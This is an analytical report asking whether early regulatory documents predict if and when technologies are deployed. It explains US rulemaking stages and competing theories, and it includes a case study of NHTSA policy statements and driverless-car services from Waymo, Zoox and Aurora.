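# Does early regulatory attention predict whether and when a technology is deployed?

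## What counts as regulatory attention and what counts as deployment

Government agencies often publish guidance or draft rules on a new technology before the public can use it, and investors, journalists and forecasters take these documents as a sign that the technology is coming. In 1991, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold, issued its first guidance on gene therapy, which treats disease by altering genes in a patient's cells. The FDA's *Guidance for Human Somatic Cell Therapy and Gene Therapy* (1998) replaced that document, and in 2017 the agency approved the first gene therapy in the US, a leukemia treatment called Kymriah. By contrast, people were already using Bitcoin when regulators first wrote about it.

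There are two things to test. The first is whether technologies that regulators write about early reach the public more often than technologies they ignore. The second is how long the lead time is, meaning the number of years between the first official document on a technology and its routine use (negative if the use came first). Early attention could predict whether a technology is deployed without predicting when. For example, an investor who took the 1991 guidance as a sign that gene therapy would reach American patients was right, but it took 26 years.

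Both tests require definitions of regulatory attention and deployment, because an official document might be a line in a government calendar or an act of Congress, and "deployed" might mean used on one patient or on a million.

### How a US agency makes a rule

A rule is a regulation with the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs federal agencies, an agency generally has to publish a draft and take comments before issuing one. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists new technologies as a trigger for rulemaking, along with accidents, lawsuits, petitions and presidential orders.

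The earliest public trace is often an entry in the Unified Agenda, the twice-yearly list of rules that agencies are working on. Each pending entry has a stage: prerule, proposed, final, or long-term, which means the agency expects to take no action for at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an entry as "not a binding commitment", and agencies never finish some of the rules they list. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* (2009) found that about a quarter of the 231 significant draft rules of 2008 had not appeared in the agenda before they were published. "Significant" is the official term for rules with large economic effects or novel legal or policy questions. That gap has probably narrowed, because a January 2025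 executive order bars agencies, with some exceptions, from issuing a rule that is not on the agenda.

Before drafting a rule, an agency can publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which describes a problem and asks for views. The agency then publishes the draft rule, formally a notice of proposed rulemaking, which usually includes the full text of the regulation and the reasons for it. The Congressional Research Service cites an audit of 12 rules at three agencies, in which ten took at least two years to reach a draft and two FDA rules took six years or more. An agency therefore starts paying attention well before the date on its draft rule, and a lead time measured from that date will be too short.

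The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the costs and benefits of draft rules classed as significant before they are published, then reviews the final versions. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were long exempt from these reviews, but an executive order in February 2025 ended that exemption, according to Ballotpedia's *Noteworthy federal agency rules*.

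The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, or longer if the rule is complex. The agency must base its decision on the evidence, not on the number of comments for and against, and it can go ahead with the draft, revise it or drop it. In April 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a limit on carbon dioxide from new power plants. It received 2.5 million comments, withdrew the draft and published a different one in January 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used that case to explain that a draft rule binds nobody until the agency issues the final version (GAO 2014). Still, agencies seldom rethink a draft completely. Sally Katzen, who ran the White House review office for most of the Clinton administration, said that by the time a draft appears "the agency is invested".

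A final rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for a major rule (roughly, one with an annual effect of $100 million or more). It creates legal rights and obligations, which is the courts' test of whether an agency action is final. An agency generally has to go through the same procedure again to repeal it, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, 128 of them without a prior draft, so someone tracking only drafts would have missed about one in nine. That share overstates the problem for anyone following technology, because 55 of the 128 were responses to COVID-19.

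### Documents outside the procedure, and a ranking

Much of what agencies write about new technologies never goes through these steps. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads the law or what it recommends. A policy statement is guidance that describes how the agency means to use its discretion. According to an appeals court that lawyers cited in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), a policy statement "only announces what the agency seeks to establish as policy". Agencies can issue and revoke guidance faster than rules, and without asking for comments.

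Guidance can still affect what regulators and firms do, however. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), FDA guidance binds neither the public nor the FDA, but FDA staff may depart from it only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes some commentators' concern that firms can feel pressure to comply even when the agency intends none. A document can also be a rule without being called one. In 2008, GAO reached that conclusion about a letter on children's insurance from the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency to state health officials. The agency had relied on the letter to turn down a request from New York.

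A waiver releases a particular party from a requirement that otherwise applies. The law treats it as a decision about a particular case. In 2025, senators asked GAO about three EPA notices that waived federal law for California's vehicle-emission standards. GAO replied, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2025), that under its earlier analysis such notices were orders, not rules. A waiver can put a technology into use on a small scale years before a general rule is issued.

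Congress passes statutes, which bind the agency itself. It can order an agency to write a rule by a deadline or to issue guidance, as it did in 2016 when it told the Federal Aviation Administration to publish guidance on drones in emergency response.

The table ranks these documents from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Document | What the agency has committed itself to | How the agency gets out of it |
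|---|---|---|
| Agenda entry, request for comment, draft guidance | Nothing | It drops the idea |
| Advance notice | Nothing beyond asking | It never writes a draft |
| Draft rule | Weighing the comments before it goes further | It withdraws the draft |
| Guidance or policy statement | Handling cases as described, unless staff can justify an exception | It revokes the document, usually without comment |
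| Waiver | Letting a particular party do a particular thing, on conditions | It revokes the waiver or lets it expire |
| Final rule | Applying the same requirements to everyone the rule covers | It starts over with a new draft and new comments |
| Statute | Whatever Congress ordered | It cannot; only Congress can |

Draft guidance belongs at the bottom of the ranking. GAO treats a finished policy statement as a rule that agencies must send to Congress, whether or not it is binding. But GAO (2024) found that even this broad definition did not cover a draft framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology on when the government may take back rights in inventions it paid for. The order of draft rules and finished guidance is more debatable. Finished guidance ranks higher here because staff act on it at once, but a draft rule usually takes more work, so a ranking by agency effort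 would put draft rules higher.

The ranking measures how committed a government is to regulating a technology, not whether the technology is allowed. A final rule can forbid a technology, and a statute that orders an agency to write rules doesn't change the technology's legal status until the agency writes them.

### Where deployment begins

California law draws this line for self-driving cars. Under the California Code of Regulations, testing means that a manufacturer's own employees, contractors or designees operate the vehicle on public roads to assess and demonstrate it. Deployment begins when other members of the public operate it, or when the manufacturer sells it, leases it or carries people or goods for a fee outside a testing program. The California Department of Motor Vehicles kept that wording when it redrafted its rules in early 2026. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver,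 then without one, before they can apply to deploy (Mishra, Reuters, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

A trial clearly falls short of deployment. The FDA approved Kymriah based on a study of 63 children and young adults, all of whom received the therapy because researchers had enrolled them. A pilot is harder to place, because ordinary people may be riding in the cars or receiving the parcels. It differs from deployment because it has a fixed scope and an end date, and is run to learn something.

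A first sale is too low a threshold for deployment, though California's definition would accept one. The EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, records that the gene therapy Glybera received EU authorization on October 25, 2012, for adults with a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism, and that its maker, uniQure, let the authorization lapse five years later for lack of demand. Xconomy's *UniQure to Yank Pioneering Gene Therapy From Market in Europe* quotes a company spokesman who said the drug had been used in one patient since it won reimbursement in 2014. The legal test would date gene therapy's arrival in Europe to 2012, even though Glybera was never deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

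Mass use is too strict a test of deployment, because some technologies suit few people. Kymriah is for leukemia patients up to the age of 25 whose cancer has resisted treatment or come back. About 3,100 Americans aged 20 and under get the disease each year, and initial treatment fails in 15 to 20 percent of them, so the drug could reach every eligible patient in that age group and still treat only about 500 a year.

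The threshold for all five technologies is therefore routine use, meaning that paying customers, patients or the public get the technology outside any trial, pilot or demonstration, and continue to get it. There is no minimum number of users. A commercial service that runs under a waiver counts if ordinary customers can buy it and it continues. Approval alone does not count, though where the law requires it, the approval date is the earliest possible deployment date. A lead time should compare a regulator's documents with use in that regulator's own territory, so China's 2003 approval of a gene therapy for cancer can't be used to measure the lead time of the FDA's guidance.

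### Hits, misses and false alarms

With both terms fixed, every technology belongs in one of four cells.

| | Deployed | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| **Early regulatory attention** | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **No early regulatory attention** | Miss (*c*) | Correct silence (*d*) |

A false alarm is a technology that regulators wrote about early but that never reached routine use. A miss is one that reached routine use before regulators wrote about it, even if they did so later. The base rate is the share of all comparable technologies that reach routine use, with or without regulatory attention, calculated as (*a* + *c*) divided by the total. Early attention predicts deployment only if the deployment rate among technologies that received it, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is higher than the rate among those that did not, *c*/(*c* + *d*).

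A hit is a technology that regulators wrote about early and that was later deployed. To test whether early attention predicts deployment, we also need to count the technologies that regulators wrote about but that were never deployed, and the ones they ignored. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies are deployed. If regulators wrote early about 50 of the 100 and ten of those were deployed, then ten of the 50 they ignored were deployed too. The rate is one in five in both groups, so early attention does not predict deployment. If regulators had instead written about only 15 technologies, with the same ten hits, two thirds of those 15 would have been deployed, against about 12 percent of the rest, and an early document would be a strong sign of deployment.

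Examples of technologies that were not deployed are hard to find. People remember the FDA's 1991 guidance on gene therapy because gene therapy arrived, while documents about technologies that failed go unread, and nobody keeps a register of technologies that regulators ignored and that then failed. Famous examples will always lean toward technologies that were deployed. In 2010, 19 years after the guidance, gene therapy in the United States would have counted as a case of regulatory attention without deployment. A report that classes a technology as "not deployed" therefore needs to give a date, because the technology may be deployed later.

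Different agencies regulate the five technologies. For autonomous vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates the vehicle, and states such as California decide who may operate one on their roads. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates drones. Gene therapies need approval from the FDA in the United States and from the European Commission, advised by the EMA, in the European Union. Cryptocurrency has several regulators, chiefly the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network for money laundering and the Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission for the markets. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a meter, has no dedicated regulator. In the United States, the EPA regulates nanomaterials as chemicals, and the FDA regulates their use in food, drugs and cosmetics.

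## Why attention might precede, follow, speed or stop deployment

Counting hits and false alarms can show whether official documents and deployment are correlated, but not why. An agency might write early because it can see a technology coming. Its document might then help the technology along or hold it back. Or the agency might be responding to lobbying or public alarm, in which case we can learn little about the technology from the document. Each explanation implies a different order of events and lead time.

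### Regulators who come late

The most common view is that law follows technology. The American Academy of Actuaries considers it normal for innovations to come before regulation, and uses the term "pacing problem" for a lag that has become unreasonable. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) blames procedure for much of the delay. He argues that agencies put off writing rules, or issue guidance instead, because they have to analyze costs, pass reviews and prepare for lawsuits. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, likewise describes informal "soft law" filling the gap that Congress and overwhelmed agencies leave. If they are right, binding rules should arrive after routine use begins, and guidance somewhat earlier, so a forecast based on early regulatory attention would miss most technologies that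 are deployed.

David Collingridge gave a deeper reason for the lag in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young enough to control, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, according to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

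Officials did discuss cars in 1908, however. Hansard (1908), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports a complaint in the House of Lords that July about dust. A royal commission had found that the dust was harming people who lived beside the roads, and had suggested altering the cars, treating the roads or regulating speed. Collingridge's dilemma therefore allows for early regulatory attention. It implies that regulators' early documents will be tentative or deal with the wrong harm, and that strict rules will come once the technology is hard to change.

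Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than the effects of the car were in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes a similar point from about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, because even a disruptive invention burns fuel and leaves waste that chemists understand. They started late, when millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but they largely caught up. They also did well with risks from scientific research. They struggled when the harm was of a new kind, when it depended on how people behaved, or when the technology was a loose collection of capabilities.

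By that reasoning, regulators would write early about gene therapy, whose dangers first appeared in research, and about drones, which can fall on people or hit aircraft. They would write late about cryptocurrency, because its harms depend on what people do with it. Lead time would then measure how well regulators understand the danger, and be a poor measure of how close the technology is to working.

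### Guidance that opens a legal path

Sometimes a company has a working product but no legal way to sell it, for instance because the law assumes that every vehicle has a driver. The company then needs a waiver or a new rule, and deployment should follow soon after it gets one. Guidance can help even when nothing forbids the product, because firms learn from it what evidence the agency will accept. This reduces regulatory uncertainty, which is firms' uncertainty about what rules will apply to them. If this explanation is right, new technologies should spread first in the places that write guidance or rules first.

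Posch's Berkeley dissertation, *More than Mere Deadweight* (2023), criticizes entrepreneurs for assuming that regulation can only get in their way. He identifies seven views of what regulators do for innovation, including useful constraint and promotion. He classes American and European policy on autonomous vehicles and gene editing as useful constraint, and policy on electronic health records as promotion. But he studies what people believe about regulation, and leaves the effect of those beliefs on outcomes to later research. His work makes it plausible that regulatory guidance speeds deployment, but does not show that it does.

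Regulators can also allow limited deployment through a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out a product within limits and without meeting all the usual rules. A mathematical model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) supports the idea. In it, a firm learns privately whether its technology is harmful, development can't be undone, and the firm wants to go further than the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, or how fast. It can protect itself best by charging one fee at the start, adding no further tax, and setting a hard cap on development.

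Because the fee doesn't grow as development continues, it gives the firm no extra reason to stop early or continue, and a firm that gets bad news will stop on its own. The cap guards against the possibility that a long run without accidents makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would stop. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the cap as its view of the technology's safety changes. Under such a policy, the first document would predict a pilot, and deployment would come in steps as the regulator raised the cap.

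It is hard to infer cause from any of these sequences. Companies with a nearly finished product have good reason to ask an agency for guidance, and any guidance issued in response would come shortly before deployment even if it had no effect. To test for an effect, researchers can compare places where the technology was equally advanced but no agency issued guidance. If firms deployed it just as quickly there, the guidance had no effect on timing.

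### Why a firm might wait

Regulation can delay a technology without forbidding it. Suppose a company is considering a $100 million factory that would make one new product and could never be resold. The regulator will announce its rules in a year, and the company thinks favorable and unfavorable rules are equally likely. Under favorable rules, the factory's earnings would be worth $180 million, a gain of $80 million. Under unfavorable rules, they would be worth $40 million, a loss of $60 million.

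Suppose a company that builds now has an even chance of gaining $80 million if the rules turn out well or losing $60 million if they turn out badly. It gains $10 million on average. Suppose it could instead wait a year and build only if the rules turn out well, and the delay would cost it $10 million in lost sales. It would then have an even chance of gaining $70 million and would otherwise lose nothing, so waiting is worth $35 million on average.

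Waiting has an advantage because the company can't undo the investment. If it could resell the factory for the full $100 million, building now would risk no loss and would be worth $40 million, more than waiting is worth.

Guidance can change the decision by changing the odds:

| Chance of favorable rules | Average gain from building now | Average gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$46 million | $7 million |
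| 50% | $10 million | $35 million |
| 90% | $66 million | $63 million |

The company builds at once only if it is more than about 86 percent sure of favorable rules. Guidance that gives it that confidence would speed up deployment, even though guidance isn't binding.

The expected date of the rules also matters. If the odds stay at 50 percent and each year of delay costs another $10 million, waiting for rules more than six years away is worth less than the $10 million the company would make on average by building now. An announcement that rules are coming next year could therefore stop a company that was about to build. A draft rule might cause a pause in investment, then a burst once a favorable final rule appeared. An investor who read the draft as a sign of imminent deployment would be too early.

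The example leaves out competitors. If a year's delay would let a rival take the market and cost the company more than $60 million, the company should build now despite the uncertainty. It might also want to launch before regulators set the rules, because a product with many customers is harder to ban. A firm can deliberately exploit Collingridge's problem of late control in this way.

### Interest groups and panics

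The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that regulators mostly respond to industries. He thought an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A critic in ProMarket thinks he overclaimed by presenting this as the rule. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now associate it with him.

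Another economist, Sam Peltzman, takes the milder position that regulation can improve health or safety and still favor large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective costs a lot of money, which an established company can afford more easily than a small one. Dickinson gives the example of Bluesky, a small social network that stopped operating in Mississippi when the state required social media platforms to verify users' ages.

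If Stigler is right, an early regulatory document is hard to interpret without knowing who wanted it. A company with a product ready to sell may lobby for rules that make the product legal, while a company whose business it threatens may lobby for rules that keep it off the market. Technologies that no organized industry supports or opposes would get little attention, however advanced they were.

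Dickinson adds fear as a cause. He describes a recurring pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it and then pass laws he calls "panicked, preachy, and prone to overreach". One of his examples is the elevator. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854, and in 1857 a department store there installed the first passenger elevator, then removed it because customers wouldn't ride. Legislatures later passed detailed laws. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator faster than about two miles per hour.

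The example is better evidence that attention comes late than that it does harm. The Minnesota law came 44 years after the first installation, and elevators spread anyway. Printing also spread despite church and royal censorship. Dickinson's cases are all technologies that survived, so they can't show whether panic ever stopped one. His argument is testable because it implies that documents should cluster after scares and publicity, whatever the state of the technology, and that many of them would be false alarms.

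Advocates of adaptive regulation accept much of his premise but reject his conclusion. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (George Washington University, September 2026) accepts that regulators know little about a technology when it is new, but recommends that they act anyway, review their rules periodically, and plan for extreme outcomes before any occur. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general law, such as negligence law, to each new case, because agencies find it so hard to revise their own rules. Collingridge's advice is similar to that of the adaptive regulation advocates, but Croy points out that keeping a decision easy to reverse costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending.

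Where agencies do regulate adaptively, the first document should be only a weak sign of deployment. A later decision to loosen a limit would be a much better one, because it suggests that the agency has seen evidence it trusts.

### Prior approval and after-the-fact regulation

The meaning of an early document also depends on whether a company needs permission. Under prior approval, nobody may use a product until a regulator permits it. Under after-the-fact regulation, a company may sell first, and the regulator acts on problems later.

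A second George Washington University study from September, *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), compares gene therapy with connected and autonomous vehicles (connected vehicles exchange data with other vehicles or with the road). It examines how agencies acquire expertise, not whether their documents predict deployment. Its evidence appears to be several years old, because *The capacity challenge*, a dataset on the same two cases, includes interviews from 2018 and 2019. But the legal contrast it describes is useful here.

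Gene therapy fitted easily into the FDA's existing system. A developer must apply to the agency before starting human trials, so almost no gene therapy can reach the market without the FDA having known about it for years. But this early attention is a poor predictor of which therapies will succeed. If 100 gene therapies enter trials and ten win approval, the FDA will have known about all 100, so its attention can't distinguish the ten from the other 90. How far each therapy has advanced through its trials is a better predictor. Guidance on gene therapy as a whole mostly shows that companies are applying, or that the agency expects them to.

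Federal standards cover vehicles, states license drivers, and a separate federal agency oversees commercial trucks and buses. A self-driving car doesn't fit this division, and no single agency's document can remove every barrier to its deployment. Federal regulation mostly happens after the fact. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve models before sale, so it may first learn of a new feature from a crash. The agency's silence is therefore weak evidence that no new technology is coming. When it does write early, it does so by choice, perhaps because an old rule stands in the way or because the technology is in the news.

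The same car can face both prior approval and after-the-fact regulation, since California requires a permit before driverless deployment. Commercial drones needed the Federal Aviation Administration's permission to fly, while nobody needed permission to launch a cryptocurrency. A drug that contains nanomaterials needs approval, but a cosmetic that contains them generally doesn't. Lead times should be positive and often long under prior approval, and short or negative under after-the-fact regulation. Comparing lead times across the two systems could therefore make a difference in law look like a difference in foresight.

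### What the record should look like

Several of these explanations could apply to the same technology at different times. The table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation and the evidence that would count against it.

| Explanation | When official documents appear | What happens to deployment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing problem | After routine use begins | It goes ahead without them | Many binding rules before the first sale |
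| Collingridge's dilemma | Tentative ones early, strict ones late | The technology spreads and becomes hard to change | Early rules that deal with the harms that later matter |
| Familiar risks | Early if regulators understand the harm, late if not | Its timing is unrelated to the documents | Early rules on unfamiliar harms |
| Guidance opens a path | Before deployment | It follows soon, first where the guidance applies | Equally fast deployment where no agency wrote anything |
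| Companies ask when nearly ready | Shortly before deployment | It follows soon, with or without the document | Documents decades before routine use |
| Waiting for clear rules | Before deployment | It stalls after a draft and jumps after a favorable final rule | Heavy, irreversible investment while rules are pending |
| Stigler's theory | When an organized industry wants them | It is faster for the industry's own products and slower for rivals' | Rules that no organized group wanted |
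| Panic | After a scare or a burst of publicity | Many of the technologies never arrive | Documents that track technical progress instead of publicity |
| Adaptive regulation | Early, with regular revisions | It grows in steps as agencies loosen limits | Early rules that agencies never revise |

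## Autonomous vehicles: policy statements from 2013 and driverless service

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its first policy statement on self-driving cars in May 2013. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, became the first company to offer the American public paid rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, in part of metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona. Autonomous vehicles are therefore a hit, with a lead time of a little over seven years.

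NHTSA did worse on timing, and it did not forecast where the cars would run. Germany and the United Kingdom passed national laws early but had no driverless taxis at the end of 2025.

### What NHTSA expected

In its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, NHTSA expected cars and driving to "change significantly in the next ten to twenty years", a forecast that covered everything from automatic braking upward. The agency knew of no cars that could make a whole trip without anyone ready to take over, and thought it too soon to say whether anyone could build one that was safe on every road. It called regulation of such cars' technical performance "premature", and advised states to allow self-driving cars only for testing, with a licensed driver in the driver's seat.

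NHTSA issued its 2013 policy statement after states and companies asked how to test self-driving cars safely, so it was responding to tests rather than to a product that was nearly ready. The agency also thought the most advanced cars might need radios to exchange data with other vehicles. It proposed requiring the radios in all new cars in 2017 and withdrew the proposal in 2023, but robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) spread without them.

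By January 2016 the agency was much more confident. NHTSA (2016) wrote that partially and fully automated vehicles were "nearing the point at which widespread deployment is feasible". It promised guidance within six months but took eight. It also encouraged manufacturers to run test fleets under exemptions from its standards, and warned that its legal authority was probably insufficient.

That guidance, the voluntary Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, asked manufacturers to assess their cars against 15 safety points and gave states a model policy. A year later NHTSA replaced it with a shorter version and invited companies to publish their own safety assessments. By March 2026, 33 companies had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency,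 extended the policy to trucks and buses in 2018 and issued a fourth version in January 2020. A year later it released a plan with three goals, including modernizing the rules, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* (2021).

The department issued its next full policy statement in September 2026. It supersedes every statement since 2016 and creates no binding obligations, according to a law firm's briefing, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026).

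| Date | Federal document | Binding? | Driverless rides open to the public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Preliminary statement | No | None |
| January 2016 | Update | No | None |
| September 2016 | Federal Automated Vehicles Policy | No | None |
| September 2017 | Second version | No | None |
| Autumn 2018 | Third version, adding trucks and buses | No | None |
| January 2020 | Fourth version | No | None; Waymo drove some invited riders |
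| June 2021 | Order to report crashes | Yes | Part of Phoenix |
| March 2022 | Rule on protecting occupants | Yes | Part of Phoenix, and free rides in San Francisco |
| September 2026 | National strategy | No | 14 cities |

The government issued policy statements most often between 2016 and 2020, before the public could ride in driverless cars. In the four years after Waymo opened in Phoenix, the government issued few general statements but two binding documents. Judging by the volume of policy papers, a reader would have overestimated how close driverless cars were in 2018 and underestimated it in 2022.

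### What became binding

The Congressional Research Service lists 11 rules on automated driving that NHTSA had worked on since 2018. NHTSA had finished one of them by March 2026. That rule, from 2022, adapts the crash-protection standards to cars without a driver's seat or steering wheel. The 2021 order bound companies immediately, although it was not a rule. It requires them to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

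The other ten were at various stages. NHTSA planned to withdraw a 2018 proposal for a national pilot program. It was still analyzing comments on a 2019 notice about obstacles in its crash-avoidance standards. In December 2020 it had asked the public how to define and measure the safety of automated driving, but that rule had not advanced either. In September 2026 the agency was drafting another advance notice, on minimum performance standards, to ask the public much the same question.

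NHTSA issued several narrower draft rules in 2026. In March it proposed changing the gear-shift and windshield-wiper standards for cars without manual controls, and in June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* correctly described the June draft as a proposal, but Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported it as a decision. An October draft covers equipment, including cyan lights, for cars that only a computer can drive, according to Carter's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (2026).

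In July 2026, NHTSA announced an interim final rule, which, unlike a draft, can take effect before the agency takes comments. The rule lets vehicles that a company built before receiving an exemption qualify for commercial use.

Some of the regulatory activity in 2026 was a reaction to cars already on the road. On July 8 NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had shown "a clear pattern" of interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). The cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A week later Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how the cars behave. Waymo had been selling driverless rides for almost six years by then, although an observer who saw only these documents might think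 the cars were about to arrive.

### Why Waymo needed no federal permission

Federal standards specify what equipment a car must have and how it must perform in tests, but they don't require a person in the driver's seat. A company can therefore add sensors and a computer to a car that already meets the standards, leave the steering wheel and pedals in place, and run it without asking NHTSA for permission. The Congressional Research Service reports that most driverless fleets have complied this way. NHTSA can still investigate the cars and order a recall.

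A car without a steering wheel needs an exemption, because several standards are written for cars whose driver uses a steering wheel. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. General Motors applied for one in January 2018 and planned to run such cars in 2019. NHTSA asked for public comment in 2019, and the company withdrew the application in 2020. NHTSA granted its first such exemption for an automated vehicle in 2020, to the delivery company Nuro, for a slow vehicle that carries no people.

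Zoox, an Amazon company, had to wait for federal permission that Waymo's fleet did not need. It first received a narrower exemption for demonstrations and began giving rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. It couldn't charge for these rides, so they don't count as deployment under the definition used here. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA gave it a commercial exemption, which lasts two years (NHTSA, 2026). According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this was the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi service, and the agency found that the car "would provide an equivalent level of safety" to one that met the standards.

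The January 2016 warning about insufficient authority therefore mattered to companies like Zoox but hardly at all to Waymo, which grew even though Congress never acted on the warning. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have eased exemptions, but the Senate did not vote on its own version, and later versions had not become law by March 2026.

### Nevada, California and Arizona

State law could still have stopped Waymo. Nevada legislated first, in 2011, telling its motor vehicle department to write rules. In 2012 the department licensed Google to test cars with two people inside. Nevada did not allow cars with nobody inside until 2017.

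California passed its autonomous vehicle law in 2012. Its testing rules took effect in 2014, and rules for cars without a driver followed in April 2018. A company needs permits from the motor vehicle department and, to carry paying passengers, another from the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise, owned by General Motors, received a limited commission permit for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and Waymo received a broader one in August 2023.

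Arizona required much less. In 2015 its governor ordered state agencies to support testing, and in March 2018 he allowed cars with nobody inside. A company only had to tell the state in writing that its car could obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system failed. Later that month, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests but left the order in place, and Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Arizona two and a half years later.

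Paid driverless rides began in the three states in the reverse order of their laws. Arizona was first in 2020, California followed in 2022, and Zoox could not charge riders in Nevada before its federal exemption in 2026. Three states are too few to show that early laws delay deployment, and Phoenix's dry weather and wide roads also make driving easier for a computer. But their experience is evidence against the idea that a technology spreads first where officials write rules first, and it suggests that what the rules demand matters more than their date. NHTSA's advice against any use beyond testing did not hold states back either. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles.

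### Robotaxis and trucks on the road

Before Waymo opened its Phoenix service to everyone, it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there, at most a tenth of them without a driver. It expanded slowly at first, opening to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Expansion then sped up. On September 1, 2026, Waymo began opening its service to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities (Holt 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). Six weeks later, anyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio could use it (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). In late October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

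Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, a German blog post). The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars. California, which requires several layers of permits, has over half of them, so Arizona's light rules helped determine where the service started but not where it became largest.

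The best count of rides also comes from California, because companies must report them to the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

Cruise started a service but did not keep it. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

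Trucks are several years behind. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab in spring 2025, though it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Texas required no permit at the time, while California's rules excluded heavy trucks. By July 2026 Aurora had ten routes and planned to have about 200 fully driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Fischer.

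Federal law is a bigger obstacle for trucks than for cars, because the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration also regulates how companies operate them. Its rules assume a human driver, who may work only a limited number of hours and must set out warning triangles when the truck breaks down. Aurora asked for an exemption from the triangle rule, which the agency refused in December 2024. The company launched its driverless trucks four months later without the exemption. In September 2026 the agency was still drafting operating rules for driverless trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*). The Department of Transportation's first policy to cover trucks came out in 2018, between six and seven years before Aurora's launch. The lead time for robotaxis was about the same.

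### Countries that legislated early

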